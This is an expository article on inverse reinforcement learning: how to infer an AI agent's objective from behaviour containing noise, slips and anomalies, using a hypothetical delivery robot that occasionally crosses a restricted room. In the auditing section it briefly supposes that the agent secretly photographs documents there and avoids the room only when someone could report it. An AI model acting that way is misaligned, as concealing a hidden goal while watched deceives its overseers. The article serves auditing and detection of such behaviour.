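# Inferring an AI System's Objective from Behaviour that Contains Noise and Anomalies

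## How an objective is inferred from behaviour

Inferring an objective from behaviour means working backwards from a record of what an agent did to what it was trying to achieve. Economists do this when they estimate preferences from choices, and roboticists do it when they want a machine to learn a task by watching a person. Machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and usually write the objective as a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible action in each situation. Behaviour rarely matches a simple objective perfectly, so the observer also needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how an objective produces actions, including how often and in what way actions depart from it.

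In a hypothetical case, an AI agent steers a delivery robot through a building and makes 100 deliveries. Route A is shorter but crosses a restricted room, while Route B goes around the room. The agent takes B 97 times and A 3 times. Perhaps it respects the restriction and made three mistakes, or perhaps it has some use for the room.

### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines with five parts: a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities p(s′|s, a) for the next state, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ, at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the agent's rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ….

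The state value V^π(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

Q^π(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[V^π(s′)]

A policy is optimal when, in every state, it takes only actions with the highest Q available there.

The delivery problem has one state (the depot) and two actions, routes A and B. Suppose that each minute of travel lowers the agent's reward by 1 unit, that B takes one minute longer than A, and that crossing the room, which only A does, lowers the reward by w units. Then Q(B) − Q(A) = w − 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning computes the route from w, whereas the observer sees the routes and tries to infer w.

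### Rewards that fit, and how many there are

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) covers the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. Ng and Russell wanted to teach skills to machines and to find out what reward a natural system optimises. The second aim is closer to that of someone observing the delivery agent.

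A reward fits if the observed policy is optimal under it. In every state, the action the agent took must have a Q-value at least as high as that of each alternative, which gives one inequality per state and alternative action. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) states the same condition using the advantage, Q minus V, which must be zero or less for every action.

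If the reward depends on the state alone, the inequalities become simpler still. Oh, in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the step from the definition of Q: the immediate reward is the same whichever action the agent picks, so it drops out and only the expected value of the next state matters. Those values are a linear function of the rewards. Write P_π for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy and P_a for the matrix under an alternative action a, and the condition is

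(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0, for every a

More than one reward can fit the same behaviour. If R = 0, every inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0, so any behaviour is consistent with an agent that cares about nothing. A reward that fits still fits when multiplied by a positive constant, and the sum of two fitting rewards also fits.

A less obvious freedom concerns timing. Suppose the agent collects 10 units on entering a corridor and pays 10 on leaving it. If every delivery that enters the corridor also leaves it, and there is no discounting, the two amounts cancel and no choice of route changes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes the general form for agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, so that every action has some probability. For any function ν over states and time steps (zero at the final step), the reward

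r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) + ν_t(s) − γ · E[ν_{t+1}(s′)]

produces exactly the policy π. Summed along a path, the ν terms cancel on average except for the one at the start, which the agent cannot affect. So an observer who knows the exact probability of every action at every moment still has one number per state and time step to choose freely.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) note in *Reward Compatibility* that infinitely many rewards fit no matter how many demonstrations the observer has. One response, which they credit to Metelli and colleagues in 2021, is to compute the feasible reward set, meaning all the rewards under which the observed policy is optimal, rather than choose one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) extends the feasible set to several suboptimal demonstrators but still needs separate strategies for the ambiguity. Ng and Russell instead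 used heuristics to choose the fitting reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from other policies.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the observer's purpose. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proved that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is enough for someone who wants a second robot to do the job as well as the first, but it doesn't explain why the first robot went through the room.

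### The delivery record under exact optimality

For the delivery record, requiring every choice to be optimal is a bigger problem than any of these ambiguities. Each delivery by route B requires Q(B) ≥ Q(A), so w must be at least 1, while each delivery by route A requires the opposite, so w must be at most 1. The record contains both, so w must equal 1, which means that crossing the room is exactly as bad for the agent as one extra minute of travel, and the agent is indifferent between the routes. The 97 deliveries by route B alone would have allowed any w of 1 or more, from a mild aversion to crossing the room to an absolute one, but the three by route A rule out every value above 1.

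The inference that the agent is indifferent doesn't depend on the counts, so a 50–50 or 99–1 record would give the same answer. Indifference is also a very strange answer for this record, because if the agent settled each tie with a fair coin, the probability of exactly 97 B's and 3 A's would be 161,700 / 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁵. An indifferent agent might instead have a habit of turning left at the depot, but then the habit, rather than the reward, would explain the whole record.

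Picking the reward with the widest margin doesn't help either. An agent that mixes the routes 97 to 3 earns 0.97·Q(B) + 0.03·Q(A) on average, which can't exceed the value of the better route. Its best possible margin over both always taking A and always taking B is therefore zero, which it reaches only if the reward values the two routes equally. More generally, Gammelli and colleagues explain that when the expert is imperfect, there may be no reward weights under which it beats every other policy, and the algorithm can return weights of zero.

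The observer could keep the assumption that the system acts optimally by adding more detail to the state. Maybe a door on route B was jammed on three of the days, so those deliveries began from a different state, in which A was the right choice. That possibility is worth checking, but routinely adding detail in this way could make any behaviour look optimal. If the state included the delivery number, for example, each of the 100 choices would be optimal under some reward chosen to fit it.

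Another solution is to grade how well each reward fits the behaviour. Lazzati and colleagues measure how compatible a reward is with a policy by the gap between what the policy earns under that reward and the most any policy could earn. Under a reward that values B g units above A, the 100 recorded deliveries fall short of the maximum by 3g. Under one that values A g units above B, they fall short by 97g. This is an improvement, because the 97 deliveries count as evidence again. However, the zero reward still gives no shortfall, so the observer needs some further reason to prefer an agent with an objective to an agent with none.

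### Bayesian inference over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the search for one fitting reward with a probability distribution over rewards. By Bayes' theorem,

P(R | record) ∝ P(record | R) × P(R)

The prior P(R) is how plausible the observer found each reward R before seeing the record. The likelihood P(record | R) is how probable the record would be if R were the agent's reward. The posterior P(R | record) is the product of the two, scaled to sum to 1 over all candidate rewards.

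To compute a likelihood, the observer needs a behavioural model as well as a reward function. The reward function ranks route A against route B, and the behavioural model turns that ranking into a probability that the agent takes each route. Let q be the probability of route B under a given reward and behavioural model. If the deliveries are independent, the likelihood of the record is q⁹⁷(1 − q)³. Under exact optimality, q is 1 when w is above 1 and 0 when w is below 1, so the likelihood is zero in both cases. That leaves only the point w = 1, which has probability zero under any smooth prior, so the posterior is undefined. If the model instead keeps q strictly between 0 and 1, the likelihood is positive and peaks at q = 0.97.

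Ramachandran and Amir assumed Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its Q value, so the agent rarely takes actions much worse than the best one. They also assumed that the agent is trying to maximise its return, isn't exploring, and follows a policy that stays the same over time. Other researchers have modelled behaviour differently. Lazzati and colleagues list works that assume exact optimality, a particular kind of randomised policy, Boltzmann choice, or a loss below some known threshold, and they point out that these assumptions would lead to different reward estimates from the same policy.

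The prior matters more here than in most statistics. If two rewards imply the same action probabilities in every state, their relative odds stay where the prior set them, however many deliveries are recorded. Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's older algorithm has an implicit prior. When applied to an optimal and fully specified policy, it returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which treats most states as having rewards near zero.

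Their experiments used simulated agents in randomly generated MDPs with between 10 and 1,000 states. One agent was a learner whose training ended somewhat short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a fixed number of steps ahead. Given trajectories from either agent, the Bayesian method recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. This is decent evidence that tolerating error helps when the agent is a competent program with modest flaws. None of these agents had a second objective, so the experiments don't show how the method would treat one.

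### Pairwise comparisons

Often the record consists of choices between two options. The standard behavioural model for these is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe its main use today. Annotators see two responses to the same query and pick the better one. Developers then fit the reward function that makes those picks most probable, and train the language model to score well on it. Sun and van der Schaar count this as a form of IRL because it infers an objective from choices. They also say that developers traditionally chose the Bradley-Terry formula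 on heuristic grounds, and that simpler classifiers often do better when the annotations are noisy.

If we treat each delivery as a comparison between the two routes, the best-fitting difference r(B) − r(A) satisfies σ(r(B) − r(A)) = 0.97, which gives ln(97/3), or about 3.48. The estimate still favours B, but the three A deliveries now lower it. Without them, it would have been infinite.

Adding the same constant to both rewards still changes nothing, because the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between them. Doubling the rewards raises the difference to 6.95, at which the agent would take route A about once in 1,000 deliveries instead of 3 times in 100. The model fixes the size of the random element in advance, so rewards are measured in units of that randomness. All of this assumes that the three A deliveries were chance events whose frequency reflects how close the two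 routes are in value. An observer who thought a broken sensor had caused them would want to leave them out of the estimate.

### When the observed agent is an AI system

These formulas do not require a human demonstrator. Sun and van der Schaar treat a language model as a policy in an MDP, where the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the transition appends that token to the text. The transitions are known and deterministic, which an observer of people usually can't assume, but the reward is unknown. The assumption of an unchanging policy is also easier to defend for a system with fixed weights than for a person who gets tired or learns, although an agent that keeps notes between deliveries can still change how it behaves.

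The behavioural model is harder to apply to an AI system. It seems reasonable to expect a careful person to make minor mistakes more often than serious ones. A software fault need not follow that pattern, because it can occur at the same rate however serious its consequences are, or every time the system receives a certain input.

An auditor also has a different purpose from someone learning a task from a human teacher. The learner can usually put three odd runs down to lapses, because the teacher wants the lesson to succeed. The auditor has to find out what an AI system is pursuing before other people rely on it, and can't assume that odd runs are lapses. The three trips through the restricted room might be random slips, the result of a fault, or a systematic mistake such as misreading a sign on the door. They might also be deliberate, meaning that the agent crossed the room because of something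 that crossing it brings about.

These possibilities call for different responses. If the trips are slips at a steady rate, about 30 of the next 1,000 deliveries will include one, and the auditor can decide whether that is tolerable. If they are deliberate, the 3% measures only how often the agent had both a reason and an opportunity, and the rate could jump as soon as either becomes more common. Both agents produce the same 97–3 record, so the Bradley-Terry fit gives both a difference of 3.48. To tell them apart, the auditor needs either an assumption about the agent's planner (the map from its reward to its behaviour, including errors) or an experiment that changes the consequences of a trip through the room.

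## Kinds of departure and the noise model each implies

Before auditors choose a behavioural model for the delivery agent, they need to consider what might have produced the three A deliveries. For each delivery, the agent starts with an objective, forms beliefs about the building, chooses a route and drives it, and a logging program records what happened. An odd entry can arise at any of these stages, and the stage affects whether the odd act was deliberate. An agent performs a deliberate act for its consequences, so it would act differently if those consequences changed.

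### Eight sources of odd episodes

In a recording error, the log is wrong but the agent did nothing unusual. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2022), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model*, describe a robot that learns to sort onions by watching a person. When the person deliberately puts a blemished onion in the bin for bad onions and the robot's camera misses the blemish, the robot records the person putting a good onion in that bin.

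In an execution error, the agent chooses an action as usual, but its body or software does something else. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017), a simulated drone can fly forward, turn round or hover. It carries out the intended action with probability 0.9 and otherwise does one of the other two at random.

Value-sensitive choice noise is a slip in the choice itself, and it is more common when the agent loses little by it. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) cites an experiment by Lim and Neary in which 2.25% of subjects made a mistake when the best move was also the one they liked better, compared with 20.85% when it was the one they liked less. This is a hard case for the definition because the paper calls these mistakes intentional and their rate clearly responds to consequences. But a mistake that becomes rarer as the potential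 loss grows still counts as a slip if the agent gained nothing it wanted.

Slips and deliberate crossings would both become rarer if the penalty for crossing rose, so a drop in crossings isn't enough to tell them apart. Removing the possible gain is more informative. If someone emptied the restricted room, an agent that crosses by accident would keep crossing at the same rate, while an agent that crossed for the contents would stop.

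A systematic bias produces the same misjudgement whenever the same kind of choice comes up. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in a gridworld, a simulated map of squares, with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. An agent that plans at most four steps ahead can see only the bottom reward, so it goes there. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choice would infer that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one. The agent chose the bottom reward deliberately, since it would go elsewhere if that reward disappeared, but it did not deliberately give up the top reward, because no change to that reward would have affected its choice.

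A false belief can also make an act deliberate in one respect but not another. If the delivery agent's old floor plan shows route A passing through an ordinary corridor, the agent takes A deliberately but doesn't deliberately enter a restricted room. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) tries to separate false beliefs from slips in an experiment where 154 people each made 50 decisions about dividing a budget. The choices contradicted a fixed utility function if the only errors were slips of the hand, but not if people could also misread prices. The paper concludes that misread prices were probably the main source of error. This is suggestive, although allowing an extra kind of error makes any theory harder to contradict.

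A glitch comes from a fault or passing condition. Suppose the server that supplies routes fails for ten minutes, the agent falls back on the shortest path, and three deliveries in that window go through the room. These trips aren't deliberate, because nothing about the room caused them. They also come in a cluster, whereas most noise models treat each action as a separate draw. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the policy ignores time and earlier events, which rules out a glitch like this one.

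An agent's goal may also depend on context. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes taxi drivers who had a different destination on each trip, so a driver could deliberately turn left at a junction in the morning and right in the afternoon. The paper gives each destination its own Markov decision process but uses the same reward weights in all of them for features such as road type and turns. Similarly, the delivery agent might cross the room only when a parcel is urgent.

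Finally, the agent may have a different objective that explains both the ordinary deliveries and the odd ones. Suppose it is trying to photograph documents in the room, and it took route B 97 times because someone was there who would have reported it. Then all 100 choices were deliberate, and the 97 trips by route B are no evidence that the agent respects the restriction.

### Boltzmann choice

The usual model of value-sensitive noise is Boltzmann choice:

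P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s, b))

The sum runs over every action b available in state s, so the probabilities add up to 1. The coefficient β sets how closely the agent follows its values. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and when β is large it takes the best action almost every time. With two actions, the log-odds of the better one equal β times the value gap, which is the Bradley-Terry model again. Ramachandran and Amir write α instead of β and interpret it as the observer's confidence in the agent's ability to choose well.

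Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths instead of single actions, so that P(path) is proportional to exp(total reward of the path). The path and action versions can give different probabilities for the same reward. Suppose three equally good routes connect two places, and at the first junction the driver chooses between route 3 and a road that later splits into routes 1 and 2. The path version gives each route a probability of 1/3. In the action version, the driver is equally likely to take either road at the first junction, so route 3 has a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each. A route can therefore look unusual under the action version only because it has more forks.

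The taxi data covered about 13,000 trips by 25 drivers around Pittsburgh. On held-out trips, the path version's most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 77.3% for the action version. Ziebart and colleagues discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy before fitting either version. This filtering is sensible for predicting taxi routes, but an auditor who filtered a log in the same way might discard the trips that needed explaining.

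Boltzmann choice is a slightly odd description of human error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that an agent can follow the formula perfectly only if it estimates the value of every action perfectly. Such an agent therefore makes mistakes only when choosing among actions, not when evaluating them.

The formula has a better justification for some AI systems. Developers often train agents to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness, and the best policy for that combined objective has exactly this exponential form. Language models also typically draw each token from an exponential formula, but the scores in it need not measure the value of the token's consequences, so the resemblance is not a reason to treat a rare output as a mistake that loses little value.

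### Why β and the scale of the reward are confounded

Rewards enter the Boltzmann formula only through the product βQ. Doubling every reward doubles every Q, so halving β restores the original probabilities. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) proves the corresponding result for two-player games, using the temperature τ = 1/β. Virk et al. explain that nobody can distinguish a highly rational agent playing for low stakes from a highly irrational one playing for high stakes.

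In the delivery problem, the agent dislikes crossing the room as much as w minutes of travel, and the detour adds 1 minute, so the record determines only the product β(w − 1), which is 3.48. The record fits a careful agent with β = 3.48 and w = 2 as well as it fits a careless agent with β = 0.35 and w = 11. More deliveries on the same two routes won't distinguish them.

Making route B one minute longer would help distinguish the two agents, provided that β stays the same and each minute still counts 1 unit against a route. The careful agent would become indifferent and cross about 50 times in 100, while the careless agent would cross about 4 times. This works because the observer knows the size of the added minute in the same units as w.

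Otherwise, the observer has to fix the scale by convention. Virk and colleagues require the vector of reward weights to have length 1. If its true length is 5, their estimate of the temperature is too low by a factor of 5, but the ratios between the weights are still right. In simulations where they misstated the length by factors from 0.1 to 10, the error in those ratios stayed small. From the ratios, an observer can tell whether an agent cares more about time or about the room, but not whether it crossed the room because it hardly minds doing so or because it is careless.

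*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a Boltzmann policy leaves the reward undetermined in two ways even when β is known. The timing of the reward can vary, as in the corridor example, and reward can move between possible next states without changing its expected value. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing agents with the same reward in two suitably different environments typically leaves only an additive constant unknown. This result also requires β to be known, because otherwise a change in the reward could offset a change in β in both environments at once.

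Most observers pick a value of β by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most current Bayesian methods require this, and tests how much a wrong value affects its own method. The tests used gridworlds, four values of β representing behaviour from random to optimal, and 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. The effect depended on both how wrong β was and the number of demonstrations.

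A single β also implies that the agent is equally careful in every situation. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) drops this assumption for people comparing pairs of AI outputs. In comparison z, the log-odds of choosing one output over the other are η_z + β_zΔ_z, where Δ_z is the gap in value, β_z measures the person's attention, and η_z is a default, such as a habit of choosing the answer shown first. Choices near 50–50 can then mean that the options are about equally good or that they differ greatly in a way the person failed to notice, and the choices alone don't determine which.

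Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose people choose A over B 52% of the time, A over C 52% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time. A wins both of its comparisons. But if each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, because it orders options by the sum of their win rates, which is 1.23 for B and 1.04 for A. Xing found a related problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The votes contained more preference cycles than sampling noise would explain, and no single reward can reproduce a cycle. An AI agent might produce the same pattern if it had a detailed map of one floor and a poor map of another.

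### Trembles

A tremble has the same probability whatever it costs. With probability ε the agent picks uniformly at random among its n available actions, and otherwise it takes the best one:

P(best action) = 1 − ε + ε/n

P(any other action) = ε/n

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) credits this model of choice to Harless and Camerer in 1994. Game theorists had already used trembles for a different purpose. *S Equilibrium* (2023) contrasts Selten's 1975 trembles, which are infinitesimally rare, with McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 quantal response model. In quantal response, mistakes can be frequent and their probability depends on payoffs, as in Boltzmann choice.

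Some AI agents are trained with epsilon-greedy exploration, a standard technique in which the agent takes a random action at a fixed rate so that it sees more of its environment. Ramachandran and Amir's likelihood assumes no exploration, so an auditor who applied it to a system left in training mode would mistake the random actions for information about the system's values.

Researchers often combine the two kinds of noise. In the experiments of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, people compared video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The reward model assumed a 10% chance that a person answered at random:

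P(x preferred to y) = 0.9 · σ(r(x) − r(y)) + 0.05

Christiano and colleagues added the random part because people make some errors at a constant rate, even when one clip is far better than the other. Under this formula, the worse option always has at least a 5% chance, which is too high for the delivery record, in which the agent took route A only 3% of the time. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) fits the constant to data instead, and notes that Christiano and colleagues did not say how they chose 10%.

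*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, simulates teachers with several flaws at once. They follow Boltzmann choice, can give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning, and then flip their answer with probability ε. This ε is half the ε of an equivalent tremble, because a random choice between two options is right half the time. A flip rate of 3% therefore corresponds to a tremble of 6%.

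### Observation models

A recording error calls for a model of the log. The observer specifies P(o|s, a), the probability of log entry o when the agent was really in state s and took action a, and then sums over everything the agent might have done:

P(o|R) = Σ P(o|s, a) · P(s, a|R), summed over all s and a

Shahryari and Doshi built a method called Robust-IRL around such a model. In their main test, a hidden robot listens to another robot patrolling a hallway and must learn the patrol well enough to reach a goal unseen. The learner starts with a guess at the patroller's reward. It calculates how probable each path is, given the sounds and that reward, and then refits the reward to all the paths, weighted by their probabilities. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle, a procedure called expectation-maximisation.

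With physical robots, Robust-IRL succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. A simpler method, which took the single most likely state and action for each sound, succeeded in 4 of 10, and moving at a random time succeeded in 1 of 10. Ten runs are too few to say much about the difference between the first two methods, but Robust-IRL also did better than the simpler method in simulation as the noise increased.

Robust-IRL requires the sensor's error rates in advance. Arora and colleagues instead estimate them, using the confidence scores that the robot's vision software attaches to each observation. After learning from videos of a person, their robot put 9 onions in the bad bin, 8 of them blemished. With a cruder estimate of the error rates, it put 11 in the bin, again including 8 blemished onions. However, Arora and colleagues assume that the observer knows which features the sensor can get wrong and that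 errors in different features are independent.

If the delivery agent always took route B and the logging program swapped the two routes in 3% of entries, the likelihood of the record would be the same as with a 6% tremble. No analysis of this log could distinguish the two explanations, but a second source could, such as a card reader on the door of the restricted room.

Execution errors need a similar model if the log shows movements, because the observer then has to sum over the commands that could have led to each movement. If the log shows commands, execution errors belong in the transition probabilities and don't affect the estimate of how the agent chooses. AI agents often record both the command and its result, which makes these errors easier to detect than in people.

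### Three explanations of the delivery record

Suppose the auditor has checked the log against the card reader and the three crossings were real. At least three explanations still fit:

- Boltzmann choice, with β times the value gap equal to ln(97/3), or 3.48.
- A tremble with ε = 6%, half of which goes to route A.
- A rule that the agent crosses the room when some condition c holds, where c held on just those three deliveries.

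Under both the Boltzmann and tremble explanations, the record has a likelihood of 0.97⁹⁷ × 0.03³, which is a log-likelihood of −13.5 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Under the rule, the record has a probability of 1, so its log-likelihood is 0. This better fit can overstate the case for the rule, because anyone who looks for c after seeing the record can always find something that the three deliveries had in common.

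Suppose a rule merely lists the deliveries on which the agent crossed. The number of crossings could be anything from 0 to 100, and there are 161,700 ways to choose three of the 100 deliveries. If the observer treats all 101 numbers as equally likely in advance, and all sets of a given size as equally likely too, the correct list has a prior probability of 1 in 101 × 161,700, a penalty of 16.6 nats. If the observer instead assumes that the agent crosses at random at an unknown rate, and treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the average likelihood of the record exactly equals that prior probability. A list chosen after the fact therefore explains the record no better than chance does.

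The evidence for the rule would be strong if the auditor had named c beforehand, say because urgent parcels were an obvious possibility, and the agent then crossed with all three urgent parcels and none of the other 97. That still wouldn't show that the crossings were deliberate, because an urgent label could also trigger a software fault.

The explanations imply different behaviour under other conditions. If the value gap between the routes were half as large, Boltzmann choice would give a crossing probability of 1 / (1 + e^1.74), or about 15%. The table gives the expected number of crossings in 100 deliveries.

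| Explanation | Gap unchanged | Gap halved | Gap doubled | Gap unchanged, c never holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann choice | 3 | 15 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Tremble | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cross when c holds | 3, if c is as common as before | whenever c holds | whenever c holds | 0 |

Another 100 deliveries with the gap halved would usually distinguish 15 crossings from 3, which is the reasoning behind experiments that vary the stakes. The rule in the table is the simplest possible, though. An agent that crosses deliberately might also consider the size of the gap, and cross less often as it grows even when c holds.

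### The effect of one grave anomaly

The choice between Boltzmann noise and a tremble matters most when an odd episode involves a large loss of value. Suppose that on delivery 101 the agent does something with a value loss of 20 under the objective that fits the other deliveries, on the scale where β = 1 and the gap between the routes is 3.48. Boltzmann choice gives this a probability of about 1 in 485 million, which lowers the log-likelihood by 20 nats, more than the previous 100 deliveries combined. Under the tremble, the episode lowers it by −ln 0.03, or about 3.5 nats, the same as each ordinary crossing, and this would be true even if the value loss were 200.

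At least one model in use is more sensitive than Boltzmann choice. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) describes Fechner's model from 1860, in which people compare the values of two options with a random error, usually drawn from a normal distribution. Extreme errors are rarer under this distribution than in the Boltzmann model. If we set the size of the error so that the agent still takes route A 3% of the time, the grave episode lowers the log-likelihood by about 62 nats.

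A penalty of 20 nats strongly affects the fit. If the observer holds the values fixed and re-estimates β, the estimate falls from 1 to about 0.67, and the predicted rate of ordinary crossings rises from 3 in 100 to about 9 in 100. The new rate contradicts 100 deliveries to accommodate one. Refitting the tremble after the same episode raises the predicted rate only to 4 in 100.

The observer could instead keep β at 1 and revise the reward, weighing the original objective against a rival under which the grave act was the obvious thing to do. This one episode multiplies the odds in favour of the rival by about 485 million under Boltzmann choice, but by only about 32 under the tremble. A Boltzmann fit is fragile to rare episodes with large losses of reward, because a single software fault can outweigh everything else in the record.

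Even without a grave act, rare events strongly influence what the model infers about other choices. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that Bradley-Terry predictions are very sensitive to small changes in observed probabilities near 0 or 1. For example, if an agent chooses X over Y 99% of the time and Z over Y 99% of the time, the model predicts an even split between X and Z. If the observer had instead seen one exception in 1,000 to the agent's preference for X over Y, rather than one in 100, the model would predict that the agent chooses X over Z 91% of the time.

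Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied more generally how far a wrong behavioural model can mislead an observer. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between the true and assumed probabilities of the actions taken. In the worst case, a tiny mismatch can make the inferred reward badly wrong. They showed this by constructing, for any dataset of continuous actions, a demonstrator who is very close to the assumed model and would most likely act as recorded. The construction is contrived, because it changes the demonstrator's probabilities at precisely the actions in the dataset.

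Hong and colleagues also proved a more encouraging result. If the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ, then

E[‖θ_inferred − θ_true‖²] ≤ (2/k) · E[KL(true ‖ assumed)]

where k measures how strongly the function curves. Halving the mismatch then halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. Experiments in gridworlds and a simulated lunar lander agreed with this, in that small mismatches did not lead to large errors for biases such as short-sightedness or wrong beliefs about how the world works.

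This guarantee does not extend to a trembling agent. As the value gap grows, the log-probability of the agent's worse action levels off at ln(ε/2), whereas a concave function that has begun to fall must keep falling. So the theorem does not cover an observer who assumes Boltzmann choice when the real agent occasionally makes errors that are as likely to be catastrophic as trivial.

Assuming a tremble avoids the problem, but it gives a break-in no more weight than a wrong turn. An auditor may find this unacceptable, because a deliberate break-in is exactly what they are looking for. Giving each episode its own reliability, or modelling particular biases, lets the auditor discount some odd episodes without discounting all of them equally.

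## Slack variables and soft constraints

A noise model assigns a probability to every possible mistake, whereas slack variables let the observer put off choosing those probabilities. The observer writes down the constraints a perfectly rational agent would satisfy, lets each observation violate its constraint by some non-negative amount (its slack), and looks for the reward that needs the least total slack.

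In the delivery problem, let g = r(B) − r(A) be the reward gap between the two routes, and suppose the chosen route's reward must exceed the other's by at least 1. This margin excludes a reward of zero for both routes, which would otherwise fit any record. Each B delivery then requires g ≥ 1 and each A delivery requires g ≤ −1, so no value of g fits a record that contains both.

With a slack variable ζ_i for delivery i, the constraints become

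g ≥ 1 − ζ_i, if the agent took B

−g ≥ 1 − ζ_i, if the agent took A

Any g is now allowed, provided there is enough slack, so the observer has to decide what slack costs.

### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, used priced slack to teach outdoor robots how to choose routes. An engineer can often draw a good path on a map, but finds it much harder to write down the costs of slopes and vegetation that would make a planner choose that path. The method learns those costs from example paths. In simplified form, it solves

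minimise ½‖θ‖² + C · Σ_i ζ_i

subject to θ·f(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ max_y [θ·f(y) + L_i(y)], for every i

Here y_i is the i-th demonstrated path, f(y) counts the terrain features along a path y, and θ holds the reward weights. The loss L_i(y) measures how much y differs from the demonstration, for example by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator didn't. The demonstration must therefore have a much higher reward than a very different path, but only a slightly higher reward than a near-copy. The term ½‖θ‖² stops the method from meeting every margin just by scaling up the reward, and C sets how heavily slack is penalized.

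At the solution, each ζ_i equals the violation it covers. Ratliff and colleagues therefore substitute the violation for ζ_i, which turns the constrained problem into a single loss function. To minimise it, they repeatedly use a planner to find the best path under the current reward plus L_i, compare that path's features with the demonstration's, and move the weights towards the features that the demonstration has more of. The method works with any fast planner, including standard shortest-path software.

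In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues gave the algorithm different example paths through the same region of a map, one that kept to the road and one that stayed out of sight. The robot's planner then behaved in correspondingly different ways in a part of the map it had not seen. This shows that the method can pick up what a teacher intends, but the teachers were trying to be clear. One of the paper's guarantees, a limit on the total error when examples arrive one at a time, also assumes that some reward fits every example with no slack. Ratliff and colleagues claim only a weaker guarantee for records with contradictions.

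For the delivery record, the loss is set to 1 for the route the agent didn't take, and the quantity to minimise is g²/2 + C × (total slack). While g is between −1 and 1, a small increase in g reduces the slack on each of the 97 B deliveries by the same amount and increases the slack on each of the 3 A deliveries by that amount. This reduces the slack term by 94C per unit of g, while g²/2 increases at a rate of g. The best g is therefore 94C until it reaches 1. When C is at least 1/94, or about 0.011, the best g is 1, with no slack on the B deliveries and a slack of 2 on each A delivery.

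This is a big improvement on the exact-optimality fit, which implied that the agent was indifferent. The zero reward would need a slack of 1 on every delivery, or 100 in total, compared with 6 at g = 1. If C is too small, though, slack is penalised too lightly and the observer underestimates the gap. At C = 0.005, for example, the fit gives g = 0.47.

### Linear and squared penalties

Ratliff and colleagues also allow a squared penalty, and used one in their experiments. Replacing ζ_i with ζ_i² in the delivery problem gives

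g = 188C / (1 + 200C)

which approaches 0.94 as C grows. The result is close to 1, but the reason for the difference matters. Under a linear penalty, each violated constraint pulls on the estimate with the same force C, however large its slack. The 97 B deliveries outvote the 3 A deliveries, and the estimate goes all the way to the margin. Under a squared penalty, the pull grows with the slack. At g = 0.94, each A delivery has a slack of 1.94 and each B delivery has 0.06, so one A delivery pulls about 32 times as hard as one B delivery, and the two groups balance.

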